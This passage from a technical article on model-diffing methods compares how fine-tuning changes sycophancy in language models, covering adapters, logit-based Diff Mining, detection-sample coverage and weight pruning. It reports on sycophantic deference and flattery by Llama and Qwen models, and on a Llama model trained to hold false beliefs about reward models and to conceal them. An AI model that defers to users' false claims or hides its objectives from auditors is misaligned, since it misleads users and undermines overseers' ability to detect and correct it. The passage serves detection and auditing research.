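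The most detailed result concerns the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider an answer. The researchers traced it to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Some of these promote hesitation words, and the others are active on the formatting at the start of the conversation. Removing both groups reduced the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved response length, without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Adding both groups to the model without adapters raised the rate from almost zero to 8.2, while adding either group alone raised it to at most 1.5.

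In the cases they examined, the researchers found no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty about it. A model trained against sycophancy might similarly learn to begin replies with "Actually" because of the prompt's format, without assessing the user's claim any better. An adapter could reveal this, whereas a latent labelled "about to disagree" would look like evidence that the training had worked.

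Adapters don't explain changes in attention, because the replacement model copies the later model's attention weights. In the reasoning experiment, those weights and the other non-MLP changes reduced the disagreement from 39.2% to 28.5% before any adapter was added, although they produced little reasoning on their own. Attention could matter more for sycophancy, since Pandey traced resistance to false claims to attention heads. If training stopped a head from carrying the user's opinion to the start of the answer, the adapters could learn almost nothing.

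Researchers can check for this before training any adapters by giving the later model the earlier model's MLP blocks and measuring its sycophancy. If this hybrid is as resistant to users as the later model, the changes in attention and the other copied weights are sufficient to produce that resistance, which would leave little to explain with adapters.

### What output scores can reveal

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, ignores activations and compares the logits that the two models assign to each possible next token. For token $v$ after text $x$, it computes

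$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{later}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{earlier}}(x)$$

The method lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position in a set of texts, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. Kocher and colleagues suggest using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions in each, and lists of 100 tokens. A second version groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts, which helps when fine-tuning taught the model several things at once.

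The method was tested on a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. The model had also been trained further to hide these beliefs. One pass over ordinary text found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked near the top, and one of the beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense.

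Diff Mining needs no access to the models' internals, but it can't distinguish deletion, suppression and rerouting, because all three can change the output in the same way. It might show that words such as "incorrect" became more likely, which would help researchers choose prompts and name the behaviour. They would also need to subtract in the opposite order to catch a fall in "absolutely" or "brilliant", because the standard version keeps only the tokens whose likelihood rose most.

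A comparison can use an SAE and still miss the two models' internals. One method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives both models' answers to a third model and applies an SAE to the third model's activations. If a flattery latent is active more often on one model's answers, those answers probably contain more flattery, but the latent doesn't show how either model produced it.

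### Features that never fire in the sample

All these methods depend on the text run through the models. Kocher and colleagues found that different texts revealed different beliefs in the same Llama model. With Spanish or multilingual text, Diff Mining found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. With mathematics problems, it found a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Narrow fine-tuning is a partial exception, because Minder and colleagues showed that it can leave traces that appear even on unrelated text.

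Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $q$ of prompts. The chance that a random sample of $n$ prompts misses it completely is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

If a feature is active on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it entirely. A sample of about 30,000 reduces that chance to 5%, but the feature may still appear only a few times, far too few to train a latent. If the feature is active only in French and all the prompts are in English, adding more English prompts doesn't help.

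Gaps in the sample can also make one mechanism look like another. If no user in the sample states an opinion, the suppressor never acts and the two models look the same. If every user states one in the training data's wording, the suppressor always acts, and a crosscoder at a later layer makes what it suppresses look deleted.

If researchers try to improve coverage by searching for the prompts on which the models differ most, they will find prompts on which suppression works. Where suppression fails, both models agree with the user, so the difference is small. Researchers therefore also need prompts on which the later model is still sycophantic, even if these look uninformative in a comparison.

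A detector that works on one kind of pressure may also need recalibrating for another. Shapira and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise sycophantic answers, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong option. It was over 98% accurate on new wordings and a new dataset, but accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the user objected after the model had answered. The classifier still ranked a sycophantic answer above an honest one about 80% of the time, so it kept much of the signal but needed a different threshold. A researcher who applied a fixed threshold to an approval latent could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the latent doesn't respond to objections.

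### From a latent's label to a motive

Even a latent that covers every kind of pressure may not represent a wish for approval. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the weights that support sycophancy have other functions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they collected 512 prompts on which each model gave in to the user, and scored every weight $w$ in the attention and MLP blocks by

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

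averaged over these prompts, where $\ell$ is lower when the sycophantic answer is more likely. A high score predicts that setting the weight to zero will make that answer less likely. They protected weights that mattered for plain questions and general instructions, then set 1,000 of the others to zero, or about one in ten million.

After pruning, Llama gave in to the same kinds of pressure on new questions 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen did so 29.4% of the time, down from 51.3%. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect. The pruned models performed close to normal on general tests, so the pruning didn't simply damage them.

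The pruned models also learned less from good sources, such as experts and textbooks, although no such source appeared in the prompts used to choose the weights. The table shows how far a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported:

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| A reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

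In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of good corrections by 53% and that of the user's mistakes by only 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, so the extent to which reducing sycophancy also weakens the response to good corrections varies between models. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the weight selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Accepting good corrections and deferring to the user's mistakes therefore depend on some of the same weights, but each also seems to depend on some of its own.

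A latent that researchers label "sycophancy" may track a general tendency to defer to claims in the prompt. But even if the same weights handle a user's claim and a textbook's claim, the model could still have an approval feature. That feature could act earlier in the network by increasing how much the model relies on the user's claim. Pruning the shared weights would then weaken deference to both users and textbooks, even though only deference to users began with approval.

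In one condition of the same study, the user wants an answer to be right but doesn't claim that it is, as in "I'd be pleased if you said B." Such a wish is no evidence about the answer, so updating on evidence can't easily explain why Llama gave in 57.7% of the time and Qwen 73.6%. The models may have given in because the answer would please the user, or merely because the user mentioned an option, as often happened with Yao and colleagues' models. A system prompt against sycophancy reduced Llama's rate of giving in to wishes to 4.3%, but its rate when the user offered an argument fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%. Llama can evidently treat wishes and arguments differently, so one latent might not cover both.

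Pruning had no consistent effect on praise either. Across three kinds of feedback, Llama's rate of overly positive responses went from 49.4% to 49.9%, and Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. If one approval mechanism drove both deference and flattery through these weights, pruning those weights should have reduced both.

To justify calling a latent an approval feature, researchers could compare its activity when a user hopes a particular answer is correct, when a user mentions that answer neutrally, and when a textbook asserts it. An approval feature should be most active when the user hopes the answer is correct. If the latent is most active when the textbook asserts the answer, and it disappears after fine-tuning, researchers would have reason to test whether the fine-tuned model still accepts corrections.
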